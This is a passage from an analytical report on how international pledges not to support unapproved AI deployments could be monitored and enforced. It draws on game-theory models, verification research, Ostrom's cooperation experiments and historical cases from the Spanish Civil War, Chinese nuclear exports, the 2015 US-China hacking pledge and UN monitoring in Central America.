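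A milder penalty is easier to carry out. If the members suspend cooperation with the offender for five years and then readmit it, the limit at 10 per cent detection is about 0.37, assuming no false alarms. That is much less than 0.9, but a credible threat deters other governments more than a harsher one they doubt. A temporary suspension also sacrifices less cooperation when the accusation turns out to be wrong.

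People who manage shared resources seem to prefer gradual penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues coded dozens of case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), she reported that they found no group using what theorists call a "grim trigger", which ends cooperation forever after one breach. Groups that lasted tended to start with very small penalties and increase them for repeat offenders. They also had active monitoring, however, often by the users themselves. A finance ministry cannot see another government's secret accounts the way fishermen can see each other's boats.

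### Promises that cost something to make

A government can try to make its promise more believable by spending money at the outset or by exposing itself to a penalty if it breaks the promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the first method *sinking costs* and the second *tying hands*. A leader can sink costs by mobilising troops, for example. When a leader ties hands, the penalty typically comes from voters or other domestic groups, who would punish him for failing to do what he said. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

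For a non-assistance pledge, setting up an expensive licensing office would be a sunk cost. Other governments could infer that the signatory probably cares about the agreement, since one that planned to cheat would gain less from the expense. But the money is gone whether or not the government cheats, so spending it does not reduce the temptation to cheat later. Hand-tying reduces that temptation by adding a penalty for cheating. A government could deposit money with the other members and forfeit it if they proved a breach, or pass a law under which its own officials would go to prison for one.

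The algebra shows what such a deposit would achieve. If the government forfeits an amount *k* on discovery, the promise holds when

g ≤ δp × (c / (1 − δ) + k).

At 10 per cent detection, a deposit of 10*c* doubles the limit from 0.9 to 1.8. At 2 per cent, the same deposit raises it only from 0.18 to 0.36, and the government would have to deposit 40*c* to restore 0.9. Tied hands thus have little effect on covert support when discovery is very unlikely, because the government is penalised only if the voters or the other members learn of the breach, whereas a leader who fails to carry out a public threat cannot hide the failure in the same way.

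*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Quek, adds two more kinds of cost, those a leader incurs in instalments and those that can later be reduced. In his experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A deposit that shrank after each year without a violation might work similarly, though nobody seems to have tried it between governments.

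Signing an agreement can itself be a signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to such institutions, which may bind their members or merely reveal something about them. If only governments with no wish to assist unsanctioned deployments sign the pledge, their later compliance is little evidence that the pledge restrains anyone. Statistics on treaty membership have the same selection problem.

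### Enough openness to reassure, too much to be safe

If detection is too rare to support the pledge, members could allow inspections, but Coe and Vaynman explain why states often refuse. Evidence that a government is complying with an agreement may also reveal where its forces are, how weak they are, or how to overthrow it. An agreement has to provide enough transparency to deter cheating while leaving the inspected state enough security, and in some cases no level of transparency does both.

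Their model has two states. One can secretly invest in arms, and the other watches it and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. In each period, the investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the arming state admits no inspectors, its rival's own intelligence detects the investment with probability τ. There is an agreement without inspection that both sides would keep if

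δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict. *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and *V* is what it gets if the agreement breaks down. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the rival could offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance that cheating would end that reward.

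If intelligence is too poor to meet this condition, the arming state can raise the detection rate by opening itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some level of openness would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is because when detection is nearly certain, a state that cheats ends up no better off than without an agreement, and an agreement saves both sides money. This qualifies the earlier worry about decisive advantages, since a large prize leads a state to break its promise mainly when the others discover the cheating too late or cannot offer enough in return for honesty.

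Inspection usually does reveal something, though. Coe and Vaynman describe Iraq in the 1990s as an extreme case. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspections at such sites, and American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

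The great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards worked in the open and a ship took years to build. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop relying on British protection.

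Coe and Vaynman's theory is more convincing because its supporting cases differ widely in period and type of weapon. These arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of them the theory explains. The model assumes there are no false alarms, which fits poorly with the case of Iraq. The American government concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons when it had no active programmes, so an honest party can look guilty if it refuses inspection for another reason.

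Another of the model's assumptions that fits AI badly is that everyone learns of the new weapons as soon as the investment succeeds, which is why λ appears on the left-hand side of the condition. A state that wants to bargain with its new weapons has some reason to reveal them, but a government that has helped a banned AI system to run may never want anyone to know, even after it has benefited. Without automatic disclosure, deterrence depends entirely on detection.

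#### Whose secrets a non-assistance pledge would expose

Inspectors could look for covert support at the data centre or at the supporter's end. At the data centre, they would see banned systems alongside commercial products and perhaps military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this mixture of civilian and military uses affects arms control. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, but rented chips are more like a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

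The problem is probably worse for the supporter. To show that it is not paying for a banned system, a government would have to open the accounts of its intelligence services, including those of companies they secretly own for other purposes. Few governments would agree to that. Iraq had a similar problem, because the same office held the evidence about its weapons and the ruler's most important secrets.

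Members of an AI pledge are therefore more likely to rely on their own intelligence and on commercial records than on inspections of each other. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to replace an informal understanding with a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge. States that expect deception are more likely to demand intensive verification. On this account, weak monitoring may reflect what the members already believe about each other rather than naivety, and a pledge copied from friendlier states would not work between rivals.

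### Whether better monitoring of AI could backfire

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that progress on one verification problem can worsen another. The article, published in the defence publication War on the Rocks, accepts that better technology can reveal more with less intrusive inspections. Its example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size.

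He expects a circular process:

1. AI tools that find banned training runs in monitoring data can also infer how a laboratory works, how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, and where the bottlenecks are.
2. The inspected state fears this and hands over less data. It also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data with better tools later.
3. Less data leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
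4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Daley also draws on the test-ban negotiations of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

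The record of arms control only partly supports the idea that better monitoring narrows the room for agreement, because better technology has sometimes made agreement easier. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on limiting nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded because satellites had made missiles much easier to count. In the 1980s, negotiators broke a deadlock over intermediate-range missiles partly by using a factory-exit sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Daley himself mentions another favourable case, an expert group that spent two decades testing methods later used in the verification system for the comprehensive test ban.

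The difference seems to lie in how much the tool reveals. A factory sensor measures one narrow thing, whereas an AI system that combines power use, satellite images, hiring and chip records can reveal many things that nobody agreed to investigate. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from other information and the inspected state can check what the monitors kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that it is unproven against a hostile government. His argument is therefore best read as a warning about broad data collection, and he has no example of an AI agreement that better analysis prevented.

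Better detection can weaken a pledge even without spying, but only if it also produces many more false alarms. Suppose new tools raise the chance of catching a guilty member from 10 to 20 per cent, and the false-alarm rate starts at 1 per cent. With δ = 0.9, the tools strengthen the pledge as long as the false-alarm rate stays below about 7 per cent. If it rises to 10 per cent, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.47.

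Daley's process would also work differently in a pledge without inspectors. Members give each other little data, so they have little to withdraw, and each can improve its own satellites or analysis without asking permission. The difficulty arises again when they share payment or rental records to trace a supporter. A bank record that exposes one front company may expose others, so a government with many front companies will want narrow sharing rules.

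Daley's most important concession is his assumption that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leading country would have no reason to accept monitoring. The promise also fails under this belief in the earlier calculation of a lasting prize.

### Keeping promises in the laboratory

Standard theory often predicts less cooperation from promises than the repeated model suggests. If players know when a game will end, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the beginning. Talking should make no difference, because nobody enforces what the players say. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this prediction in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by comparing groups that could make agreements, groups that could punish,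 and groups that could do both.

Players in groups of eight received tokens in every round. They could put each token into a safe investment, which paid five cents, or into a shared pool, which paid well at first but badly once the group put in too much. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but standard theory predicts that selfish players will put in 64. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that players who had 10 tokens each and could not talk earned on average 37 per cent of the maximum. With 25 tokens each, they could overuse the pool more, and they earned slightly less than zero.

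In one version, the players could meet face to face before each round, but made their decisions at private terminals. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not how much each player had contributed. This is similar to finding a banned system without knowing who supports it. The players could see that somebody had cheated and complain to the whole group, but could not punish the culprit.

Even so, groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned almost the maximum, and players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5 per cent. With 25 tokens each, groups earned 62 per cent of the maximum and players broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. Talking helped, but it helped less when players had more scope to cheat.

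The other versions used 25 tokens. Players could now see what each player had done and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. Theory predicts that nobody will pay to punish, since the whole group benefits but one player bears the cost.

| Condition, with 25 tokens each | Share of maximum earnings | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | No agreement to break |
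| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 39%, but the costs of fining cancelled the gain | No agreement to break |
| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the costs of fining | Not given |
| Groups that chose their own agreement and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that were offered this choice and declined | 56% | 42% |

Players punished each other far more than theory predicts, and more often when fining cost less. They mostly fined those who had overused the pool, but some fined players took revenge on the most cooperative members, whom they suspected of having fined them. Without an agreement, the costs of punishment therefore offset its gains. Governments that impose sanctions on suspected supporters before agreeing on what counts as assistance could face a similar problem.

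The high earnings of the groups that chose their own fines are weaker evidence for self-made agreements than they appear. Ostrom's Nobel lecture puts those earnings, after subtracting the fines, at 90 per cent of the maximum, the highest in the series. But only six groups took part, and the four that adopted an agreement did so by choice. They may have contained more cooperative people than the two that declined, so the difference between 4 and 42 per cent is probably not all due to the agreement. The players also had experience of earlier versions of the game.

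A later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a game in which the benefits of cooperation were nonlinear, as they usually are with real resources. The ability to punish did not increase cooperation, with or without an agreement. Non-binding agreements worked much better, even without punishment. It remains unsettled whether fines help, since Ostrom's groups did better with both fines and an agreement, but punishment alone did not work well in either experiment.

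None of these games included the errors that matter most for covert support. The experimenters reported the group's total accurately after every round, so players could always tell that someone had cheated, even if they could not tell who. This corresponds to a *p* of 100 per cent for detecting that cheating had occurred, with no false alarms.

A field experiment in Colombia comes closer to a setting where detection is rare. Ostrom's lecture describes how Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis asked people in ten villages to decide how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages, people could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters imposed a rule that limited everyone's harvesting time to the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for offenders. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could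 talk and had no rule.

Ostrom takes this as evidence that outside enforcement can displace voluntary restraint. But the villagers under the rule never had the chance to talk to each other, so the result could also mean that a weak threat of inspection cannot replace conversation. Both readings are reasons not to replace regular meetings between members of an AI pledge with a token inspectorate.

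### From small stakes to states

These experiments show that people often keep promises nobody can enforce, and that agreements have more effect when the temptation to break them is smaller. The results are not limited to students, since more than 200 Colombian forest users behaved in broadly the same way as university students in a version of the game. Fishermen in Brazil who contributed more in a related experiment also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

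Governments differ from all these players in ways that mostly make covert cheating easier. Students who broke an agreement had to face the people they had cheated, and according to Ostrom an angry remark was often enough to change their behaviour. An intelligence officer who pays for a data centre never meets the other members, and the diplomats who do may not know about the payment. The officer may also see the deception as a duty to his country, whereas the students had no one outside the group to be loyal to.

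The stakes also differ in kind. Players lost cents and could start again in the next round, while a government might believe that one successful breach would give it a permanent military advantage. Experimenters cannot reproduce that belief with small payments. But governments can keep records, hire analysts and write detailed agreements, which eight students cannot do in a few minutes.

The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how often states would cheat. Their results support regular meetings and penalties that members choose themselves, but they cannot provide values of *p*, *q* or *g* for a real pledge.

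## Three pledges without an independent monitor: Spain, nuclear exports and commercial hacking

Governments have made similar promises before. In 1936, most European governments promised to keep weapons out of the Spanish Civil War. In 1996, China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection, and in 2015 China and the United States promised each other not to support commercial theft by hackers. No independent body checked whether these promises were kept. The parties watched one another, and journalists and private companies made much of the evidence public.

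### Arms for Spain, 1936 to 1939

General Francisco Franco and other officers rebelled against the Spanish Republic in July 1936. Germany and Italy began to help the rebels, known as the Nationalists, almost at once, and France sent some aid to the government. France and Britain then proposed that every country stay out, because they feared a wider European war. Italy, the Soviet Union and Germany accepted within four days of each other in August. The parties renounced all direct or indirect traffic in war material, and 27 states eventually supported the arrangement.

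The promise left out two important forms of help, foreign soldiers and oil. Germany and Italy agreed to restrict "volunteers" only in January 1937, when they believed Franco already had enough supplies. Texaco and Shell sold oil to the Nationalists throughout the war, including 3.5 million tons on credit, more than twice what the Republic imported.

A committee of the members' own diplomats supervised the agreement from London. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all sat on the subcommittee that handled daily business, so the main suppliers helped judge the accusations against them. The committee had no observers in Spain for its first seven months. It approved a plan for observers in November 1936, after German and Italian delegates had delayed it by demanding that it also cover air transport, which nobody could check effectively. Portugal, which had a long border with Spain, refused observers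 and accepted only staff attached to the British embassy.

The scheme finally started in April 1937, with observers at ports and land borders and warships along the coast. Britain, France, Germany and Italy each patrolled a zone, so two of the four navies belonged to Franco's suppliers. The full patrol lasted only about a month, according to *Interests Eternal and Perpetual* (Sanchez, 2000), a history thesis on British policy and the Royal Navy. At the end of May, Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser *Deutschland* and killed 31 people. German ships shelled the town of Almería in revenge, and Germany and Italy left the patrol. They came back in June but soon left again, after Germany accused the Republic of attacking another cruiser. By one estimate, 42 ships escaped inspection between April and the end of July, and nobody watched the air route.

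Foreign support continued on a large scale throughout:

- Germany had at least 5,000 soldiers in Spain by December 1936. By the following summer, the Nationalists owed it 150 million Reichsmarks.
- Italy had as many as 60,000 men there in early 1937, according to its accusers.
- The Soviet Union started to arm the Republic in the autumn of 1936, when the agreement was plainly not stopping Germany and Italy. Most historians put its deliveries at more than 600 aircraft and 300 tanks.
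- Poland, a much smaller power, sold the Republic about $40 million of arms, mostly old ones at inflated prices.

Poland's method most resembled that of the trading company in the invented case. Polish officials sold through international brokers, and the paperwork named customers in other countries, mainly in Latin America. Historians have since identified 54 shipments from two Baltic ports.

Germany and Italy could not hide help on this scale for long. On 9 August 1936, Germany told Britain that it had sent no war material and would send none, which was false. A German Junkers aircraft had already come down in Republican territory, and Germany said it was only a transport plane. Later, German and Italian delegates called their troops volunteers. Mentioning the operations was a crime in Germany. A private commission of inquiry in London collected evidence of breaches, but the Comintern,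 the Soviet-led association of communist parties, secretly sponsored it. Outside investigators can partly replace a verification body, but covert backers can use them too.

In terms of the repeated game, offenders were almost certain to be discovered but faced almost no punishment from the committee. Claude Bowers, the American ambassador to Spain, later called the committee "a shameless sham". The Soviet Union was the only member to respond strongly, and it did so by breaking the agreement too. Britain mostly kept its word and France only occasionally broke its own, so the Republic lost its two most obvious suppliers while Franco kept his.

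British ministers judged non-intervention more kindly. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, described it as "a leaky dam, better than no dam at all", and claimed in 1937 that it had prevented a European war. Sanchez argues that Britain wanted to stop the war from spreading and keep Spain's territory intact, and that non-intervention was the best policy available for those aims, though a short-sighted one. Nobody can test whether a wider war would otherwise have come in 1937. But the fear of one explains why Britain tolerated so many breaches, since confronting Germany or Italy risked starting it. Members of an AI pledge could easily tolerate breaches for the same reason, to avoid a confrontation between nuclear powers.

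#### Why the submarine patrol did better

In August 1937, Italian submarines began a secret campaign against merchant ships in the Mediterranean. One also fired torpedoes at the British destroyer *Havock* but missed. Britain and France called a conference at Nyon in Switzerland the next month, and Italy and Germany declined to come. UK Parliament's *International Agreement for Collective Measures Against Piratical Attacks in the Mediterranean* (1937) lists nine signatories, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

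The text reproduced on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, required the signatories' navies to counter-attack and, "if possible", destroy any submarine that unlawfully attacked a non-Spanish merchant ship. In a broadcast that appears in the Hokitika Guardian's *Piracy Patrol* (1937), Eden said the rule also applied to a submarine so close to the scene of an attack that there was "no reasonable doubt of its guilt". Britain and France provided 60 destroyers. Three days after the conference, the signatories extended the arrangement to attacks by surface ships and aircraft, in a text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library.

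Submarine attacks became rare. The historian Willard Frank, in the conference volume *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, credits the patrols with keeping the "pirate" submarines at bay. This is less certain because Italy had already paused its campaign before the patrols began, and Britain and France knew it. Events in early 1938 are better evidence that the patrols worked. The two navies relaxed their patrols in January, submarine attacks soon resumed, and the navies returned in full strength in February. After that there was little submarine activity.

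The Nyon agreement's main advantage over the London committee was probably that nobody had to prove who owned the submarine. The agreement did not mention Italy, and diplomats spoke of "piracy" by unknown attackers. A destroyer captain needed to know only that a submarine had attacked a ship, which he could establish from a visible attack at a known place. He also had standing orders, so an Italian delegate could not delay him by adjourning a meeting or bringing up air transport. Britain and France also had a direct interest in enforcing the rule because the submarines threatened their own shipping.

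Italy could also stop fairly easily, without admitting anything. On 30 September it joined the arrangement by signing an agreement with Britain and France, which BAILII's *Agreement Piracy in the Mediterranean (Supplementary to the Nyon Arrangement)* (1937) records. Mussolini had meanwhile sent Franco two submarines, and Italian and Nationalist aircraft took over many of the attacks on ships. Nyon had an easier task than the committee because the patrol suppressed only one form of support and left the arms deliveries alone.

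An AI pledge could copy part of this design by having members agree to shut down any unapproved deployment they find, regardless of who is paying for it. In the invented case, the host country would cut off the servers on the day it discovered the banned system and investigate the trading company afterwards. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the destroyers operated on the open sea and in the signatories' own waters, while a data centre is on the territory of a government that may be protecting it.

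### Ring magnets for Pakistan

A sale that China never admitted led to its promise of May 1996. Pakistan was enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that spin the gas at high speed, and needed special ring-shaped magnets for their bearings. The journalist Bill Gertz, in an account published by the Hoover Institution, writes that Pakistan bought 5,000 of them for $70,000. An arm of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation made them. Gertz dates the deal to December 1994, but *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan, 1996), a report for the US Congress, dates the sale to 1995. One date may refer to the contract and the other to the delivery.

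After four months of difficult talks with the Clinton administration, China agreed not to sell such equipment again and not to assist "unsafeguarded" nuclear facilities in any other way, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reported. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to make sure nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The promise was not entirely new. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises Congress, lists it as a "reiteration" of China's position on safeguarded transfers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already restricted China's nuclear exports.

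No inspector could check China's promise not to help nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* explains that safeguards apply only in the country that receives nuclear supplies, and that even the strictest version, "full-scope" safeguards, only extends inspections from the importing plant to all of that country's other declared nuclear facilities. Any breach of the promise would also happen at facilities that inspectors did not visit. A pledge against helping unapproved AI deployments could have the same flaw if monitors visit only the data centres on an approved list.

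In practice, therefore, American intelligence agencies did the monitoring. According to Gertz, the National Security Agency intercepted a communication about the magnets roughly a year after the deal. The public learned of it on 5 February 1996 from his article in the Washington Times, and within days a senator had the article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996). The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, noted that the US government had still not declassified any intelligence reports on Chinese nuclear sharing with Pakistan. Outsiders had to rely on leaks, which are an erratic form of monitoring because a leaker chooses what to reveal and may be trying to change his own government's policy.

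Another leak soon cast doubt on the new promise. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service in Amsterdam, described a Washington Times article about a top-secret CIA memorandum. According to the memorandum, the State Department protested to China on 30 August 1996 about the alleged delivery of a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for Pakistan's nuclear facilities. A delivery under a contract from before May would be a weaker case against China than a new sale, though the promise made no obvious exception for earlier contracts.

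#### Whether Chinese leaders knew

China said it had not known about a Chinese company's magnet deal, and according to WISE this claim prevented the sanctions that American law would otherwise have required. The Los Angeles Times compared the outcome to a consent decree, in which a defendant accepts restrictions on its future conduct without admitting guilt.

The claim of ignorance was at least plausible. The National Security Archive suggests that the sale may have happened because the central authorities could not always control events as China's market economy grew more complex. A $70,000 order is also small enough to escape a minister's attention. But the manufacturer belonged to the state nuclear corporation, whose managers presumably knew what the magnets were for. The government could therefore have found out about the sale, though state ownership doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing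 knew.

Both governments had good reasons to leave the question there. China avoided sanctions and an admission. The Clinton administration avoided a damaging dispute and obtained a promise that its officials praised as a major step. The harshness of the penalty was again a problem, because mandatory sanctions on a country of China's size over $70,000 of magnets would have done so much harm that the United States also looked for a way out. A smaller automatic penalty, such as a temporary ban on dealings with the company involved, would probably have been easier to apply, and it would not have depended on what Chinese leaders knew.

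China's nuclear exports caused less concern afterwards. In October 1997, China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that agree which nuclear items need safeguards. Eurasia Review reports that American concern about China's nuclear cooperation with Pakistan continued "at a lower level", mainly over power plants at Chashma. In 2004, the United States supported China's entry into the stricter Nuclear Suppliers Group, although China was not applying full-scope safeguards to its projects in Pakistan.

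In 2002, the Congressional Research Service cited the director of central intelligence, who still considered China a "key supplier" of technology that conflicted with non-proliferation goals, particularly missile and chemical technology. It also noted that technical assistance had become more ambiguous. Some of the apparent improvement in nuclear exports may therefore have been a shift to help that was harder to classify. Pakistan also already had the magnets when China made its promise, and it kept them and tested a bomb two years later. A promise about model weights could likewise come after the weights had been handed over.

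### Commercial hacking after September 2015

At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) limits the pledge to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

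The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline, but they created no inspectorate. Private security firms, which companies hire to find and remove intruders, did much of the public monitoring. The best-known count of intrusions came from the American firm FireEye. At the end of 2013 it had bought Mandiant, a smaller firm that had accused a Chinese army unit of commercial theft earlier that year.

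FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company's analysts suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. The analysts identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

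The 90 per cent fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity, but it concluded that the agreement was one point in a longer series of changes. Even so, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

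#### How far to trust the count

The chart shows *active* intrusions in each month, so one that lasted a year presumably appears twelve times. Some intrusions are also discovered long after they begin, so the chart would have missed a break-in from early 2016 that a company reported to FireEye in 2017. The blog emptywheel made this point at the time, and also criticized FireEye for not showing where the decline had taken place. Delayed discovery could exaggerate the fall in the last few months, but it is a less convincing explanation for a decline that had already lasted two years.

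FireEye acknowledges that what it can see also depends on who its customers are. But it had no obvious reason to invent a decline, because less hacking meant less business. About six weeks after publishing the report, it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its projects cleaning up after attacks had become shorter and smaller, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. However, the lost revenue shows only that FireEye encountered fewer large intrusions, which would also have happened if hackers had become better at hiding.

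Four explanations are compatible with at least part of the data.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Activity stayed low in the months after it | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| American pressure | Prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the fall; Washington threatened sanctions in 2015 | Public exposure and Chinese reforms came in the same years |
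| Military reorganisation | Xi centralised cyber operations and cracked down on officials who used state resources for themselves | The main reorganisation came in December 2015, when the fall was about 18 months old |
| Better concealment | Some groups replaced tools that researchers had exposed | At least one group changed nothing, and FireEye could still see it |

American pressure fits the timing of the decline best, although timing is weak evidence when so much else was happening. The pressure also cannot be fully separated from the promise. Press leaks in the weeks before the summit suggested that the White House was preparing sanctions, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*, the threat seemed to have worked, since the agreement followed. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's chief executive,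 Kevin Mandia, credited several causes, and a senior American official declined to say that China was fully complying. The promise clearly did not start the decline, but it may have helped to prolong it by giving Washington an agreed standard to cite in its complaints.

#### Intrusions that might not break the promise

Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one case, intruders at an American technology company collected files on navigation software and seemed to be preparing to remove them. In the spring of 2016, others entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, but FireEye did not observe any theft there.

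Even a complete record of these intrusions would not have shown whether China had broken its pledge. Navigation software could help an army as easily as a company, and FireEye said it could not classify such thefts definitively without knowing how the thief used the data. An accuser also had to show that the Chinese government had knowingly supported the hackers. FireEye's 72 groups probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the state directed all of them to the same degree. In The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*, a threat analyst said the government's role "can be very difficult to find" when it works through contractors.

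By the end of 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of violating the promise. In December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The men were beyond the reach of American courts, so the charges served mainly as a public accusation. They may still have put some pressure on China, if the earlier fall in hacking was partly a response to the 2014 indictments.

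The phrase "knowingly support" is the most important warning from this case for an AI pledge. The two governments set a high standard for proving knowledge and also required a commercial purpose, and private investigators could not directly observe either. A pledge that bans assistance to any unapproved deployment, whatever its purpose, would at least remove the need to prove purpose.

### The trouble with counting three cases

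Investigators or intelligence agencies found evidence in all these cases, but governments often had reasons not to act on it. Britain wanted to avoid a European war, and the Clinton administration wanted a workable relationship with China. The three accused governments could also concede much of what had happened and still dispute their own responsibility. Germany and Italy called their soldiers volunteers, and China blamed a company for the magnets and denied any part in the hacking.

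Behaviour seems to have changed more when a breach carried a specific penalty. Submarines became rare when destroyers had orders to sink them, and the threat of sanctions preceded both of China's promises. The London committee threatened nobody and changed little. This pattern is consistent with the repeated-game model, but there are only three examples, and other events could explain each of them.

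These three cases would not show that most such pledges fail, even if all three had failed completely and had been picked at random from every pledge of this kind. If 63 per cent of pledges succeeded, the chance of drawing three failures would still be (1 − 0.63)³, or about 5 per cent.

The cases are not a random sample either. They are famous because evidence of breaches came out, and historians write less about pledges that were kept, so broken pledges look more common than they are. Undetected support has the opposite effect, because it looks the same as compliance. If Poland's brokers had left no records, Poland would appear to have kept its pledge.

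It isn't even clear what to count as a pledge or a failure. The Spanish agreement could count as one failed pledge or as 27 separate pledges, some of which governments mostly kept. The hacking pledge could count as a success in 2016 and a failure in 2018. To calculate a useful success rate, researchers would need to list the pledges and define failure before they knew the outcomes.

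## What monitors found in Central America, Afghanistan, Libya, Congo and North Korea

The parties to the pledges on Spain, ring magnets and commercial hacking had to monitor one another. In the five cases in this section, the United Nations appointed outside monitors. They checked whether anyone was helping rebels in Central America, Afghanistan and Congo, either side in Libya's civil war, or North Korea's weapons programmes. They found a good deal of prohibited help, most of which continued after they found it.

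Four things have to happen before a secret supporter pays for breaking a promise:

1. Detection: somebody notices that help is arriving.
2. Attribution: somebody shows who is giving it.
3. Publication: the evidence reaches the other members or the public.
4. Punishment: the supporter loses something because of it.

These steps can happen in a different order. A government can punish an offender based on secret intelligence, and a newspaper can publish evidence of foreign help before anyone knows who provided it. But if nobody detects the help, or nobody is willing to punish it, the other steps achieve very little.

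### Central America: a promise without the main supplier

In August 1987, the presidents of Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua signed the Esquipulas II agreement. Each country promised to stop aiding irregular forces in the others and to prevent anyone from using its territory to attack a neighbour. At the time, the contras were fighting Nicaragua's government, partly from camps in Honduras, and El Salvador accused Nicaragua of arming the guerrillas who were trying to overthrow the Salvadoran government.

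The contras' main backer, the United States, did not sign. The presidents asked outside governments to end such aid, but the request was not binding. The International Verification and Follow-up Commission was responsible for checking compliance, and the Nicaraguan magazine Envío reproduces some of its findings. Nicaragua tried to compensate for the lack of a binding commitment by agreeing to free certain prisoners under its amnesty only once the commission certified that states inside and outside the region had stopped aiding irregular forces. Continued American aid could therefore delay their release.

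The commission could easily name the United States because Congress debated aid to the contras in public. In January 1988 it reported that American military aid was continuing, and the five presidents disbanded the commission the same month. Congress narrowly rejected further military aid in February, but the commission probably had little influence on that vote, which ended a long dispute in Washington.

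The next monitors arrived almost two years later. ONUCA was a force of 260 unarmed officers for all five countries, according to UN Peacekeeping, the UN department that runs such missions. They patrolled by car, helicopter and boat, mostly in border areas where governments alleged violations. ONUCA reached full strength only in June 1990.

When a government complained, ONUCA passed the complaint to the accused government, asked it to cooperate with an investigation, and sent the results to both governments. It received relatively few complaints, perhaps because there were few violations or because governments saw little point in a procedure that warned the accused before investigating. ONUCA could not stop anyone from moving weapons, and it was not "staffed or equipped for the detection of clandestine activities".

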